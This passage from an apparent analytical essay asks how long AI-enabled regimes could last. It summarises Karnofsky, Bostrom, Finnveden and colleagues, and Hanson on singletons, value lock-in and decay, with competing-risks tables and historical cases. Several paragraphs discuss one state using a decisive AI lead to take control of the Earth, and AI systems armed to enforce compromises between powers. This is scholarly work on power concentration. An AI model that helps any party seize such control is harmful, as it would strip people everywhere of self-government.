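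Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove most of the causes of change in past societies, including death, the turnover of generations, rulers' limited control and natural disasters. Competition between societies is the cause that he thinks technology is least likely to remove, although he gives three ways in which it might end:

- One country could gain such a large lead in AI that it takes control of the Earth.
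- The major powers could divide up territory, eventually including space, and commit themselves not to attack one another.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

The first would help only the country that won. The second protects the countries that make the agreement, but it does little for a small state like Venice, which France and Austria agreed to divide between them. The third would help small regimes too, and North Korea's nuclear weapons already give it a limited version of that advantage.

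Finnveden and colleagues add that rival powers could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to do it. A closed regime could keep its rules under such a compromise, but only if the other powers accepted those rules.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that a decisive lead in AI could produce one. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees about how easily anyone could gain such a lead. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says he is sceptical that one AI system could suddenly become far more capable than all others. He told The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition will probably remain strong, and that it is one of the most reliable guides to strange future worlds.

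### What closing three gaps buys

Even if outside powers remain a threat, AI can still help with faction, succession and enforcement. The competing-risks calculation shows how much that might help, assuming again that an empire's yearly risk of ending is 0.45% and that each of the four requirements accounts for a quarter of it.

| Effect of AI | Risk of ending per year | Mean life in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
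| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45% | 220 | 1% |
| Cuts the three internal risks by 90% | 0.15% | 677 | 23% |
| Removes the internal risks | 0.11% | 880 | 32% |
| Removes them, but doubles the outside risk | 0.23% | 440 | 10% |
| Removes them, but quadruples the outside risk | 0.45% | 220 | 1% |

If AI gave a regime perfect control at home but also made the outside world four times as dangerous, the regime would be no safer. A smaller increase would cancel the benefit if outside powers accounted for more of the risk to begin with. In the simulation of farming states, neighbours annexed 70% of the states that ended. With that share, a 43% rise in outside risk would cancel the whole benefit of removing internal risks.

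These calculations again treat the risks as independent, although outsiders often came when a throne was in dispute. But the conquerors of 343 BC and 1797 did not need a dispute.

### Would a regime without rivals last?

Even a regime that ruled the whole world might not last forever. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats*, a 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists, challenges Bostrom's claim that a singleton could prevent every threat to its existence. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate any possible agency, whatever that agency did. An agency might delay such a threat, but only for a finite time. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe, for example through heat death, in which no energy remains to process information. Others are the exhaustion of an essential resource and vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical change that would spread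 at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The objection is probably correct, but it matters little to whether a regime could last a million years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a dominant institution would end when usable resources ran out, and mention alien civilisations as another limit. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. None of the four regimes fell to a threat of this kind, because in each case a different action could have delayed or prevented the fall.

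Hanson's other doubts concern much shorter periods. He argues that living forever does not guarantee stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that a world government might decay as large software systems do. Programmers keep changing these systems to add features or suit new hardware, and the parts come to depend on each other until every change is hard to make. Rewriting can help for a while, as it did when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, but people almost always end up replacing large software systems. A world government would also have no outside competitor to punish it for such decay, and if it failed, the whole world would fail with it.

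It is unclear how well the analogy fits. Hanson cites evidence that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. Arbesman found the same constant risk for empires. Scheffer and colleagues' finding that young states grow more fragile as they age fits Hanson's view better, and he later added it to his post. The error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe would not solve the problem, because it reverses accidental changes, and this kind of decay comes from deliberate ones.

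In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that most complex systems that adapt lose some of their ability to adapt further. A regime could avoid such decay by making no changes at all, but it would then have to meet every future problem with the solutions it already has. Finnveden and colleagues think a stagnant institution could last millions of years on Earth if it has prepared for rare disasters. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be about 37%.

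They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if an asteroid or a volcano filled the sky with dust. But it would have to develop and maintain that protection before it stopped changing, and it would have to know which dangers to prepare for. In 1639 the shogunate prepared for Portuguese priests and Christian rebels, but the steamships that arrived in 1853 ran on a technology that nobody had invented when it closed the country.
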